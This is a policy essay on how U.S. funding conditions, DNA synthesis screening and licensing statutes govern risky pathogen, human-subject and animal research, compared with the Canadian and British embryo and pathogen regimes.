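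The government has since tried to make screening normal by setting rules for the customers it funds. The *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, from ASPR, HHS's preparedness office, describes the first version. Scientists with federal life-science funding could buy synthetic DNA, or machines that make it, only from firms that followed the framework. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US* told funded scientists to expect to check their suppliers from 26 April 2025. Nine days after that date, Executive Order 14292 gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework, but they took 18 months.

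The replacement for the 2024 DNA synthesis screening policy came out on 5 November 2026 and takes full effect in October 2027. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security nonprofit, sets out the main rules. Recipients of federal life-science funding and their subrecipients must buy only from certified "Adherent Suppliers". To qualify, a supplier must verify its customers and screen orders of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of a DNA strand, with a system that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. It must also report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. A benchtop synthesiser, which prints DNA inside the buyer's own laboratory, must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, apart from limited offline use. CITI Program's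 *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that the 2024 version relied mainly on suppliers to vouch for themselves.

A grant condition on purchasing can affect people who never took a grant. Once a supplier has built a screening system for its university customers, it may find it simpler to screen everyone. 王 (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* that Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology hopes suppliers will do this. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, sees the same incentive abroad, where suppliers that want access to the American market may adopt American screening rules without a treaty.

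NTI notes, though, that a supplier with both kinds of customer may lawfully leave private orders unscreened, and a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening at all. Careful firms then compete with cheaper ones that skip the checks, a problem the policy's preamble acknowledges. This helps explain why DNA manufacturers want to be regulated. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) records that in June 2026 some of their leaders and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking for mandatory screening by statute. *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, had asked the White House to apply the purchasing rule to entire entities and urged Congress to put it into law, so that suppliers would not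 face "policy whiplash" between administrations.

The rule also has technical gaps. Esvelt points out that an attacker could order many fragments shorter than 50 units from different suppliers and join them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins adds that the policy covers only new benchtop machines. It encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange machines already in laboratories but does not require them to. NIST has to write the standards, verify the screeners and test suppliers, with no assurance that it will have enough money.

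### Research that stays on a computer

The purchasing rule matters more because the July policy's funding ban largely exempts purely computational work, such as designing a new biological agent with software. The exemption ends when laboratory work begins, so the policy applies as usual to a proposal that includes plans to make or alter an organism designed on a computer.

This line makes some sense, because a design cannot infect anyone until somebody builds it, and a ban on software could stop a great deal of harmless biology. But a university group could use a grant to develop a model that designs viral genomes, then publish the model and leave someone else to build the virus. If that person works in a federally funded laboratory, the purchasing rule should make them order the DNA from a supplier that screens orders, but someone with private funding can choose a supplier that doesn't.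 The policy directs the White House science office to convene a group to monitor developments in AI and biology, but it gives the group no power over the people who build the models.

### Laboratories with no grant to lose

The July policy strongly encourages institutions that take no federal money to set up equivalent oversight for research that meets its definitions. It warns that failure to do so "may affect future eligibility for federal funding and contracting".

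Institutions that have not agreed to grant conditions cannot breach them. An agency could still count poor oversight against them when choosing among applicants. Formal debarment would be harder, because the government must show cause and give the organisation a chance to respond. Ignoring a recommendation would be a weak ground by itself, although the debarment rules include a catch-all for serious conduct that affects an organisation's fitness to do business with the government. The risk of being rejected or debarred may well influence a start-up that hopes to sell a vaccine to HHS one day, but it gives an owner who never intends to apply no reason to comply.

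In December 2022, a code enforcement officer in Reedley, a small city in California's Central Valley, noticed a garden hose running into a warehouse that was supposed to be empty. Inside was an unlicensed laboratory run by Prestige Biotech, a company connected with the sale of COVID-19 and pregnancy tests. It held nearly a thousand mice and thousands of containers of biological material, some labeled with the names of pathogens such as HIV, malaria and the coronavirus. City and county officials closed the laboratory using building rules, public health powers and court warrants.

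The federal government had far fewer legal grounds to act. The company had no federal research grant for an agency to terminate. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) inspected the site and reported no select agents, which left nothing to enforce under the main pathogen statute. A House committee later criticised the CDC for declining to test the samples and reported that local officials had found a freezer labelled "Ebola", the name of a select agent. Federal prosecutors charged Jia Bei Zhu, the man behind the business, over misbranded test kits, false statements and fraud, but not over keeping pathogens unsafely.

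The Reedley laboratory, which was discovered because of a hose, lacked the basic oversight that a university laboratory gets through its grants. No public evidence shows DGOF research there, so a rule confined to such research might have missed it. The case doesn't prove that private laboratories are secretly enhancing viruses.

In a second case, on 31 January 2026, the FBI and Las Vegas police searched a house linked to Zhu, who was in federal custody. They found refrigerators and containers of unidentified liquids, and police arrested the property's manager on a hazardous-waste charge. Because of the link to Zhu, the case is weak evidence about how common such laboratories are, but it shows that closing the Reedley site had not ended the problem. The authorities again had no research grant whose conditions they could enforce against the people involved.

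### The missing strategy for unfunded research

In May 2025, Executive Order 14292 gave the director of the White House science office 180 days to draw up a strategy for DGOF research done without federal money and put it into effect. The aim was to "govern, limit, and track" such work. The Congressional Research Service observed that earlier policies had not covered research without federal funding. The strategy was also to bring DNA screening to privately funded settings. If officials lacked the legal authority for any of this, they were to send the president a legislative proposal by the same deadline.

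The deadline fell on 1 November 2025. In the Washington Examiner article *Washington must protect Americans from dangerous biological experiments*, Robert Redfield, a former director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Robert Moffit of the Heritage Foundation noted the following spring that it had passed. In June 2026 the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) asked the science office by letter what further statutory authority, if any, it needed from Congress to tighten control of DNA synthesis. The White House does not appear to have published the strategy or the proposal by early December. Officials may have sent the president a draft privately, since the order did not require them to release one.

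When the pathogen policy came out in July, NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, wrote that "the entirety of the biomedical research enterprise must assess and monitor risks", as Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reported. For research outside federally funded institutions, the policy offers little beyond its warning and an interagency working group to explore new rules. The policy sets the group no deadline and does not require it to publish anything, so the government has replaced an overdue duty to produce a strategy with an open-ended duty to consider the subject. The DNA policy of November 2026 could have carried out at least the screening part of the original order, but it only encourages suppliers to apply the same checks to buyers without federal money.

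## Statutes that bind research whoever pays for it

The select agent rules bind any laboratory that holds a listed agent, whoever funds it, but the government could not enforce them at the Reedley laboratory because inspectors reported no listed agents there. Canada and Britain have licensing statutes that apply in more circumstances. The record of each regime can be used to test the usual objections to licensing research.

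### Getting permission to keep plague bacteria

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with white-supremacist ties, ordered plague bacteria by mail from an American supplier. Congress responded in 1996 by regulating transfers of dangerous pathogens, but laboratories that already held them still needed no permission. After the anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people, Congress passed the Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002, which extended the rules to possession and use.

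The 2002 act requires HHS to list each agent and toxin with "the potential to pose a severe threat to public health and safety", in the words of the U.S. Code's *Enhanced control of dangerous biological agents and toxins*. HHS must consider how an agent affects people, how contagious it is, and whether treatments and vaccines exist. The Department of Agriculture (USDA) keeps a parallel list for threats to animals and plants. CDC and USDA's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) jointly run the Federal Select Agent Program.

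Suppose a vaccine company with no federal money wants to work with *Yersinia pestis*, the plague bacterium. The bacterium is in Tier 1, the listed agents that pose the greatest risk if misused. The company applies to CDC for a certificate of registration, names a responsible official, and states which agents it will hold, in which rooms and for what work. It also submits its security, biosafety and incident-response plans. The certificate lasts up to three years, and the company must have it amended before adding another agent.

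Every employee with access to the bacteria needs a security risk assessment, in which the FBI checks them against criminal, immigration and other records. The law bars several groups from access, including fugitives and people convicted of serious crimes. Because plague is in Tier 1, the company must keep assessing its employees' suitability after they are cleared. Inspectors may visit before CDC grants the certificate, and afterwards they may arrive without notice and copy records.

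Once registered, the company can run most experiments without further approval. The exceptions are a few "restricted experiments", such as making plague bacteria resistant to a drug that doctors use against plague, if the bacteria aren't known to acquire that resistance naturally. Otherwise officials mainly ask whether the company can contain and guard the bacteria. The statute covers more laboratories than P3CO did, but officials review most of their work less thoroughly, because the P3CO group also asked whether an experiment's benefits justified its risks.

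A violation can cost an individual up to $250,000 and an organisation up to $500,000, and the government raises these amounts for inflation. Possessing a listed agent without registration is also a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, or up to ten for someone in a barred group.

### Few fines and some closures

In 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program had 230 registered entities. About 50 of them were commercial (17%) or private (5%), though some of these may also hold federal grants. Officials conducted 196 inspections that year. Eighteen people were refused access, and 8,902 had active clearances. The program referred one entity to APHIS's enforcement branch and none to the HHS inspector general, and it suspended no registrations.

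Such figures could reflect good compliance or lenient officials. The program's guide, *Severity Spectrum of Inspection Departures and Enforcement Actions*, describes milder responses that come before a fine, including extra inspections and a voluntary corrective action plan. Two entities were on such plans in 2024. Fines were rare in earlier years too. By July 2015 the inspector general had received 68 referrals under the 2002 act and found violations in 30 of them, according to congressional testimony summarised in doc.surf's *Select agent*. Violators had paid about $2.4 million, an average of $80,000 per case.

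The program's power to stop work has mattered more. In 2007 CDC suspended all select agent research at Texas A&M University, which had failed to report a worker's infection with *Brucella*, a bacterium that mainly affects livestock. The university later paid $1 million. In 2019 CDC halted select agent work at the Army's main biodefence laboratory, at Fort Detrick in Maryland, partly because of problems with its wastewater treatment. Full operations resumed the following spring. CDC could order both suspensions no matter who paid for the research.

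Inspection has also missed serious failures. In 2015 the Defense Department disclosed that Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah, had spent about a decade shipping live anthrax that its staff believed they had killed. Inspectors also visit only the laboratories they know about. According to *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention proposes enhanced reporting*, a summary of a proposed rule, listed agents have turned up in unregistered facilities at least 100 times since 2003. In 2014 government scientists found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom on NIH's campus.

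### What a list leaves out

The main weakness of regulating by list is that it misses organisms built from unlisted parents, however dangerous the result. Boston University's hybrid coronavirus was not a select agent because neither of the two SARS-CoV-2 variants used to make it was one. The rules do cover modified forms of listed pathogens, so a laboratory cannot escape them simply by modifying one.

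HHS had tried to close part of this gap a year earlier, in November 2021, by listing any SARS-CoV-2 virus that researchers had deliberately given virulence factors from the original SARS virus of 2003. The rule took effect on 17 November, before public comment. Laboratories had a month to declare such viruses and until 15 February 2022 to register them. Officials can therefore act quickly once they have identified a dangerous combination, but they had not listed the one Boston University chose.

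Ordinary additions to the select agent list take years. SARS killed nearly 800 people in 2002 and 2003, but HHS did not propose listing the virus until 2009 and did not add it until 2012. The statute requires a review of the list every two years, but in its latest rule USDA (2024) notes only that the review was "initiated" within two years of the end of the previous one. That review began with a call for comments in March 2020. The departments proposed changes in January 2024, issued final rules that December and put them into effect on 16 January 2025. CDC's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2024) still left other proposed changes to the regulations for a separate rule.

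Removing an agent is just as slow. The January 2025 changes took five agents off the list, including three species of *Brucella*, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Changes to the Select Agent and Toxin List* (2024). Those three were among the agents that laboratories most often registered with CDC. Researchers studying brucellosis in cattle and bison had long complained that the listing held back vaccine work.

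The July 2026 funding policy avoids this problem because its coverage depends on outcomes. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes this as a move from a limited list of pathogens to an approach based on the possible consequences of research. The new approach creates uncertainty, and even some scientists who want tighter rules fear that the policy's vague wording will confuse researchers, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). A funding agency can handle some vagueness by questioning an applicant before it pays. A criminal statute can't be as vague, because American courts can strike down a law that doesn't tell people clearly what it forbids. Congress could not safely base a crime on "non-trivial likelihood" without defining the phrase much more precisely.

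### Canada's open definition of a pathogen

Canada once regulated mainly the laboratories that imported human pathogens, so a laboratory that obtained its samples within Canada could escape federal control. The Human Pathogens and Toxins Act of 2009 closed that gap by forbidding anyone to knowingly possess, use, produce, store, transfer or dispose of a human pathogen or listed toxin without a licence, unless an exemption applies.

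Canada sorts microbes into four risk groups. The act lists pathogens, but it also covers any unlisted microbe that meets the definition of Risk Group 2, 3 or 4. Group 2 includes organisms that can make people ill but seldom seriously, while Group 4 is for those that cause severe disease, spread readily and usually have no effective treatment. A newly made virus therefore comes under the act as soon as it fits one of these definitions. The laboratory has to assess the risk group itself and may get it wrong.

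The Public Health Agency of Canada may issue a licence if it considers that the activities pose no undue risk to public health or safety. An applicant that does research must appoint a biological safety officer and explain how it will manage biosafety and security across the organisation. Staff need a security clearance only for the most sensitive agents. Inspectors can enter a laboratory, open containers, take samples, copy records and seize material, but they need consent or a warrant to enter a home. Working without a licence is an offence, and the penalty depends on the risk group and the seriousness of the breach.

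Under this law, the Reedley operator would have needed a licence to store HIV or malaria parasites, even if the facility held no select agents. Boston University would also have needed one for its hybrid virus, since Canada places SARS-CoV-2 in Risk Group 3. But a Canadian licence authorises kinds of work at a facility, so one that already covered such viruses might have allowed the experiment without a separate review of its benefits.

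In 2009, scientists protested the bill's broad scope, objecting to criminal penalties for routine work with common bacteria. Parliament amended the bill, and the government phased the act in, so the full licensing system did not start until December 2015. The agency now oversees roughly a thousand licences. Licence holders must report laboratory exposures, and they usually report several dozen a year. The number of unreported incidents remains unknown, but the reports give Canada a national count that the United States lacks. American reporting duties vary with the agent and the funder, and no single repository collects the reports, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025).

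### Britain's licence for each embryo project

Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 comes closer to requiring a full research review than either pathogen statute. It applies to creating, keeping or using a human embryo outside the body. A scientist needs a licence from the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority for each research project, whether a public council, a charity or a company is paying.

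The authority must be satisfied that the project serves a purpose set out in the law, such as understanding infertility or serious disease, and that it needs to use embryos. It sends applications to outside experts and inspects the premises. Its inspectors can enter licensed premises, examine equipment and copy records. Unlicensed work carries up to two years in prison. The maximum is ten years for acts that no licence can permit, including keeping an embryo for more than 14 days.

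American law on embryo research depends on funding. Since 1996 Congress has barred federal money for research that destroys human embryos, but no federal statute generally forbids the same work with private money. In 2017 a team at Oregon Health & Science University reported editing genes in human embryos without federal funding. British scientists had needed permission from the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority for similar work.

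The British authority has licensed roughly two dozen research projects at a time in recent years, few enough to review each one. No embryo researcher appears to have been prosecuted for working without a licence, which is consistent with good compliance but doesn't prove it. Reviewing every project in biology would be impossible, but NIH paused only 40 projects under the gain-of-function order. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2023 estimate by Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy, that a quarter of American human pathogen research takes place in the private sector. If the same share held for the riskiest work, private laboratories would add about 13 projects to NIH's 40. Other agencies also fund such research, and the private share of the riskiest work could be quite different, but an American licensing body would probably review dozens of projects rather than thousands.

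### Delay and cost

Licensing can be quick when the regulator understands the request. Kathy Niakan of the Francis Crick Institute in London applied in September 2015 to edit genes in human embryos, and the British authority approved the work on 1 February 2016. The authority took longer with a less familiar proposal, to put human genetic material into animal eggs. Two teams applied in November 2006, but the authority paused to consult the public and did not grant licences until January 2008.

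The Federal Select Agent Program does not publish a comparable figure for licensing decisions, but it reports that it issued 164 final inspection reports in 2025. They took an average of 19 business days, and 88% met the program's 30-business-day target. Review under grant conditions has not been obviously faster. The NIH projects suspended in 2025 have waited longer than the British animal-egg teams did, and the panel meant to review them may not exist yet.

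Cost is a stronger objection. In a 2010 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues found that American anthrax and Ebola research cost roughly two to five times as much per published paper after the 2002 act as before it. The rules cannot account for the whole increase, because the government was also spending heavily on biodefence in those years and new laboratories are expensive before they produce any papers. Still, the rules do impose costs, and small laboratories have fewer projects over which to spread them. Canada reduces the burden by requiring less of laboratories that handle lower-risk organisms.

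### Definitions that science overtakes

The British act shows that an activity-based trigger can also go out of date. It originally defined an embryo in terms of fertilisation, but after the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1996, scientists could in principle create a human embryo by cloning, without fertilising an egg. Opponents of abortion argued in court that such embryos fell outside the act, and in November 2001 the High Court agreed. Parliament banned reproductive cloning within weeks. An appeal court reversed the ruling in 2002, and in 2003 the House of Lords, then the highest court, confirmed that the act covered cloned embryos.

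Judges will not always be able to read old wording that broadly. Scientists can now grow structures from stem cells that resemble early embryos, and the act's licensing rules do not cover them. British researchers adopted a voluntary code for this work in 2024. Canada's open definition is better suited to new organisms, but Parliament still had to choose risk to human health as the criterion in advance. A statute can allow for new developments by letting the regulator add items quickly for a limited time, subject to later review.

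### Regulators that run or fund laboratories

A regulator may be lenient with scientists it works with every day, and the risk is greater if it runs its own laboratories. CDC helps enforce the select agent rules and also works with select agents. APHIS inspects CDC's laboratories to reduce this conflict of interest, but the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in 2017 that the select agent program was still not structurally separate from every laboratory it oversaw. Canada has a similar problem, since its public health agency licenses laboratories and runs the country's highest-containment laboratory, in Winnipeg.

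CDC's closure of the Army laboratory suggests that the agency can act against another part of the government, though it is weaker evidence of how CDC treats itself. *Envisioning an Independent Bioresponsibility Authority* (2025), from Texas A&M's Bush School, proposes a regulator separate from any agency that funds, conducts or promotes life-science research. British law requires some of that separation for embryo research. The chair of Britain's embryo authority cannot be a doctor, an embryo researcher or someone who directly commissions or funds such research, and people from those groups must make up less than half of the other members.

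Grant conditions carry a similar risk. NIH decides whether to fund an experiment and also checks whether the applicant has described the experiment's dangers honestly. Officials who want a promising project to succeed may find it hard to do both jobs well.

### Work that moves elsewhere

The Congressional Research Service warns that strict limits on gain-of-function work could push it to countries with fewer rules. It also points out that, without legislation covering private companies, researchers could move to American institutions outside federal oversight. A statute covering those companies would leave researchers who wanted to avoid the rules with only the option of moving abroad, which is harder.

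The record does not show that much research has moved abroad. Dias and colleagues found that more people were publishing on anthrax and Ebola after 2002, and that American collaboration with foreign scientists on Ebola grew. Biodefence funding probably explains much of this, and a count of papers cannot detect an experiment quietly moved overseas. In Britain, the Crick Institute sought permission for embryo editing instead of taking the work abroad. British law is also stable, which matters to scientists planning research over several years. This evidence does not rule out the loss of a few dangerous projects to countries with weak oversight, and even one might matter if it involved a pathogen that can spread worldwide.

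### What the bills in Congress would change

The U.S. Senate's *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), S. 854, has advanced further than any other bill on reviewing dangerous experiments, but it would not license private research. It would create an independent board of nine members, including five scientists from outside government, and no agency could fund high-risk life-science research without the board's approval. The July 2026 policy leaves the final decision to the funding agency, so the bill would move that power to a board with no research budget of its own to protect.

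The board would learn a little about private work, because an applicant for federal life-science money that declared high-risk research, or any active work with a select agent, would have to disclose who was funding all its active research. The board could then ask questions, but its approval power would cover only federal awards. Applicants would make the declaration under penalty of perjury, and a knowingly false one would also lead to referral for suspension or debarment. Neither sanction would affect a company that never applies for federal money. A Senate committee approved the bill in July 2025, according to AIP's *Risky Research Review Act of 2025* (2025), and reported it to the full Senate without amendment that September. A similar bill, H.R. 1864, is before the House.

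S. 738 would put more pressure on universities. As the Congressional Research Service describes it, the bill would suspend all federal research grants to any institution conducting dangerous gain-of-function research. A university could lose its physics grants over a privately funded virus experiment. This is still a funding condition, so it would not affect a laboratory with no federal grants.

Two House bills would write the May 2025 executive order into law. AIP's *Executive Order 14292 Act of 2025* (2025) lists one of them, and PolicySoup's *H.R. 4729* (2025) records the other, which went to committee that July. Either would make the order's funding rules harder for a later president to revoke. But for research without federal funding, the order only directs officials to devise a strategy, so making it law would not by itself require a private laboratory to do anything.

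The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), S. 3741, would affect private research by regulating its suppliers. Anyone selling synthetic DNA or synthesis machines in the United States would have to follow federal screening rules, whoever the customer was. The Commerce Department would list dangerous sequences and could add new ones provisionally through a fast procedure, avoiding some of the delays of the select agent list. Sellers would also share information to catch customers who split a dangerous order between several companies. A company that broke the rules could owe up to $750,000, and a court could order it to stop. But a private laboratory that already had its materials, or obtained them without ordering DNA, could still run its experiment without permission.

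H.R. 3029 is more modest and would improve DNA screening tools without requiring private suppliers to use them. The text scheduled for a floor vote in July 2026 would authorise $5 million a year from 2027 to 2031 to support research and technical standards for screening at NIST (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

| Bill | Whom it would bind | Effect on privately funded experiments |
|---|---|---|
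| S. 854 and H.R. 1864 | Funding agencies and applicants for federal money | Some disclosure by applicants, but no approval |
| S. 738 | Institutions with federal research grants | Grants at risk if the institution does dangerous work |
| H.R. 4729 and its companion in aim | Agencies and recipients of federal money | No direct duty on unfunded laboratories |
| S. 3741 | Sellers of synthetic DNA and synthesis machines | Screening of purchases, but no review of experiments |
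| H.R. 3029 | NIST | None |

None of these bills would require a privately funded laboratory to get a licence for a dangerous experiment. S. 3741 could help bring about such a requirement, because it would give the White House science office 90 days to assess federal biosafety and biosecurity powers and plan improvements. Evans, Lim and Jeffery (2026), in *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 is a Major Step*, welcome this as a practical start on improving a system that still lacks clear, accountable oversight. The office would then have another 90 days to tell Congress which new powers the government needs. The 2025 order called for similar advice, but only for the president.

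## Fields that have both funding rules and statutes

Congress has also considered whether to regulate privately funded research by statute in other fields, and its decisions have varied. Drug trials on people and experiments on some animals come under a statute as well as a funding rule. Congress considered a statute for recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining genetic material from different organisms, but never passed one. Companies followed the funding rule voluntarily.

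### Two sets of rules for research on people

The Common Rule is the policy that most federal research agencies apply to studies on people that they conduct or fund. Unless a study is exempt, as many simple surveys are, an institutional review board (IRB) must approve it before it starts. The IRB, a committee with at least one member from outside the institution, checks that the risks are reasonable given the expected benefits and that participants will give informed consent.

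An institution accepts the rule by signing an assurance, a written commitment to comply whenever it takes part in federally supported research on people. One assurance lasts five years and covers all of an institution's federally supported studies. In February 2025, 12,533 were active. The *Federalwide Assurance (FWA) Form Supporting Statement* from OHRP, the HHS office that enforces the rule, traces the assurance requirement to the Public Health Service Act, which requires HHS to obtain assurances from everyone who applies for its money to study people. This funding rule is therefore backed by an explicit command from Congress, unlike much of the 2026 pathogen policy.

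The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates trials of drugs, medical devices and certain other products, whoever pays for them. A company that wants to test an unapproved drug on people must normally file an application and wait 30 days, during which FDA can put the trial on hold. An IRB must also approve the trial, under rules much like the Common Rule. The company can't avoid these requirements by refusing grants, because it needs FDA's permission to sell the drug and FDA can reject data from a trial that broke the rules.

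Many institutional review boards (IRBs) work under both regimes. The Government Accountability Office's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) found that 58% of active American IRBs reviewed both FDA-regulated and HHS-sponsored studies. An NIH-funded drug trial has to satisfy both sets of rules. A drug company's own trial has to satisfy only FDA's rules, and an NIH-funded psychology experiment usually has to satisfy only the Common Rule.

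### Unchecking the box

For decades, an American institution could check a box on its assurance to apply the Common Rule to all its non-exempt human research, including studies without federal funding. OHRP could then investigate those studies as well. The institution's consent thus extended a funding condition to these studies without a new statute.

Institutions gradually withdrew that consent. In the 1990s more than three-quarters of them checked the box, according to *Experts* (2013), a report in the trade newsletter IRB Advisor. By about 2012, OHRP data showed that 37% had unchecked it completely. Another 32% still applied the Common Rule to everything but had dropped HHS's extra rules for groups such as children and prisoners. Among institutions with accredited human-research programmes, 51% had unchecked it completely. These institutions had passed an outside assessment of their procedures,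 so they probably didn't uncheck it through carelessness.

Universities that stopped applying the federal rules to unfunded research mostly wanted to spend less time on harmless studies. An official at the University of Southern California told IRB Advisor that under the federal rules her staff would have had to report a participant whose eyes became dry from staring at a screen. Stanford stopped requiring annual reviews for about 1,000 nonmedical studies and instead checked on them every three years, with random audits of consent forms in between. Both universities still reviewed unfunded research, but under rules they could change themselves. The University of Nevada, Reno's *Flexibility Policy*, updated in August 2026, likewise allows lighter review only for studies that pose minimal risk and have no federal funding.

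A large share of university research was potentially affected. AAHRPP (2022), the association that accredits these programmes, reported that at its median academic member, 58% of the research on people was unfunded or internally funded and 18% had government sponsors. The figures cover only accredited institutions and don't show how much of the risk lay in unfunded work, which includes many surveys and reviews of old medical records.

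In 2015 HHS proposed to apply the Common Rule to clinical trials at any institution that received federal money for research on people, even if someone else paid for the trial. *A Framework for Navigating Institutional Review Board (IRB) Oversight*, a 2016 article, listed this change among the main reforms researchers should expect. The final rule, issued in January 2017, dropped the proposal.

In March 2026 OHRP removed the box. The new assurance, OHRP's *FWA Form to 2029*, applies only to research that a federal agency conducts or supports. A university may keep Common Rule standards for its other studies as internal policy, but OHRP can no longer enforce them for those studies. State law covers some of these studies. Maryland requires all research on people in the state to follow the federal rules, and Virginia has its own statute for studies that no federal rule covers.

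The pathogen policy of July 2026 extends some duties to privately funded work at universities when HHS has just given up a similar arrangement for research on people. The history of the box suggests that universities will accept wide coverage until the paperwork grows, and then try to get out of it.

### Inspections and sanctions compared

GAO compared how the two agencies inspected review boards in fiscal years 2010 to 2021.

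| | OHRP | FDA |
|---|---|---|
| What brings a study under its rules | HHS money or staff | A regulated product |
| Inspections completed | 88 | 1,599 |
| Of these, prompted by an allegation | 59 | 130 |
| Share of its boards or their organisations inspected each year | Under 1% | About 13% |
| Studies examined in a typical inspection | 30 to 50 | Up to 3 |

At the rates in the table, OHRP's 29 routine inspections would have covered between 870 and 1,450 studies in twelve years, while FDA's 1,469 could have covered as many as 4,400. OHRP told GAO that its inspections were more thorough. It sends eight to ten people, who also watch the board at work, but this doesn't make up for the difference in numbers. Two-thirds of OHRP's inspections followed an allegation, so an institution that nobody complained about had little reason to expect a visit.

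OHRP has since become less active. Its *DCO Activity Data* shows 17 active cases in the first quarter of fiscal 2019 and three in the first quarter of fiscal 2026, although institutions submitted 183 incident reports in the latter quarter. The office told GAO in December 2025 that staff cuts were slowing its efforts to improve how it chooses inspection sites. The decline began before those cuts. Public Citizen, an advocacy group, cites a 2017 inspector general's report that found a steep fall in formal investigations.

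FDA's oversight also has gaps. Independent review boards, which are often commercial companies, handle about half of the clinical research FDA regulates, but they made up less than 5% of the boards it chose to inspect. FDA now plans to inspect each independent board at least once every five years. Inspecting every review board that often would take more than 300 routine inspections a year, about three times what the agency can manage.

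When OHRP finds a violation, it can require corrections or restrict or suspend an institution's assurance. A suspension stops federally funded research on people there. Between 1998 and 2002, HHS suspended or restricted such research at eight major hospitals and universities, according to IFP, a think tank. One was Johns Hopkins, where OHRP halted nearly all of it in July 2001 after Ellen Roche, a healthy volunteer, died in an asthma study. Research began to resume within days, but the suspension probably alarmed other universities more than most fines would have.

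FDA can stop a review board from approving new studies, bar a trial from enrolling more people, or end the trial if that won't endanger those already in it. It can also disqualify a board or its parent institution. FDA's *Clinical Investigators* explains that a disqualified researcher may not receive any experimental products, so changing employers or funders doesn't restore access. More often, FDA sends a warning letter. FDLI's *Compliance Challenges for Clinical Research Sites* counts 42 such letters to trial sponsors and investigators from research inspections in fiscal years 2019 to 2024. Of these, 25 cited a failure to follow the study plan.

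### Studies on people that neither rule covers

A study can fall outside both the funding rules and the statutes if it receives no federal money and tests no regulated product. *Citizen Scientists as Human Subjects* notes that such a study needs no IRB review when it takes place outside a university, unless it concerns a product under the Environmental Protection Agency's rules. Most universities review all their studies on people anyway, so the gap mainly affects studies run by companies and amateurs.

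Facebook ran the best-known experiment of this kind in January 2012. For a week it altered the mix of cheerful and gloomy posts that nearly 690,000 users saw, to see whether the tone of their own posts would change. Two Cornell University researchers helped design and analyse the study, but Cornell's review board decided that it did not need to review the study because Facebook had collected the data. The journal that published the results later expressed concern about consent, and acknowledged that Facebook, as a private company, had no duty to follow the Common Rule.

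New equipment can increase the amount of research that neither funding rules nor statutes cover. *Ethical Oversight and Social Licensing of Portable MRI Research* asks whether marketing or education researchers who scan people's brains outside hospitals might fall outside the federal frameworks. The FDA regulates the scanner as a medical device, but a researcher may be using it to study shoppers rather than to test the scanner itself.

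### Private laboratories, but not their mice

Animal research also has a funding rule and a statute, but here the statute leaves out most of the animals.

The Public Health Service (PHS) Policy applies to animal research funded by NIH and other PHS agencies. It covers all live vertebrates, including rats, mice and fish. As with research on people, Congress required the rules by statute (a 1985 act), and an institution must sign an assurance and set up a review committee. NIH can withdraw the assurance, which makes the institution ineligible for this funding.

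Congress passed the Animal Welfare Act in 1966 in response to public anger over dealers who stole pet dogs and sold them to laboratories. The Act covers research facilities that buy or transport animals in commerce or take federal money, so it reaches almost any company that experiments on a covered species. A facility must register with USDA and have a committee review its experiments. USDA must inspect each facility at least once a year, although the journal *Science* reported in 2021 that inspectors had begun looking at only part of some privately accredited laboratories.

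In the early 1970s USDA excluded rats, mice and birds from its rules. Animal-welfare groups challenged the exclusion, and a district court ruled in their favour in 1992, but an appeal court threw the case out because the groups had no standing to sue. After a second lawsuit, USDA agreed in 2000 to start writing rules for these animals. Research organisations turned to Congress, which in 2002 changed the statute itself to exclude rats, mice and birds bred for research.

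USDA counts roughly 800,000 covered animals in American laboratories each year. No official count exists for rats and mice. Larry Carbone, a laboratory-animal veterinarian, estimated in 2021 that laboratories used about 111 million of them a year, more than 99% of laboratory mammals. Research advocates think this estimate is far too high. Even if the true number were 10 million, the excluded rats and mice would outnumber the covered animals by more than ten to one.

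| Experiment | PHS Policy | Animal Welfare Act |
|---|---|---|
| Monkeys at a university, with NIH money | Applies | Applies |
| Mice at a university, with NIH money | Applies | Does not apply |
| Monkeys at a company with no federal money | Does not apply | Applies |
| Mice at a company with no federal money | Does not apply | Does not apply |

Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company, is funded by investors, but USDA could still inspect its work on monkeys and pigs, and did after former employees complained of rushed experiments. In 2023 the department said it had found no violations except one from 2019, which Neuralink had itself reported. USDA had no authority over the company's work on rats and mice. Some companies seek private accreditation that covers all their animals, but they can give it up at any time.

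The statute also bars USDA from making rules about the design of an experiment, so the facility's own committee decides whether a painful experiment is worth doing.

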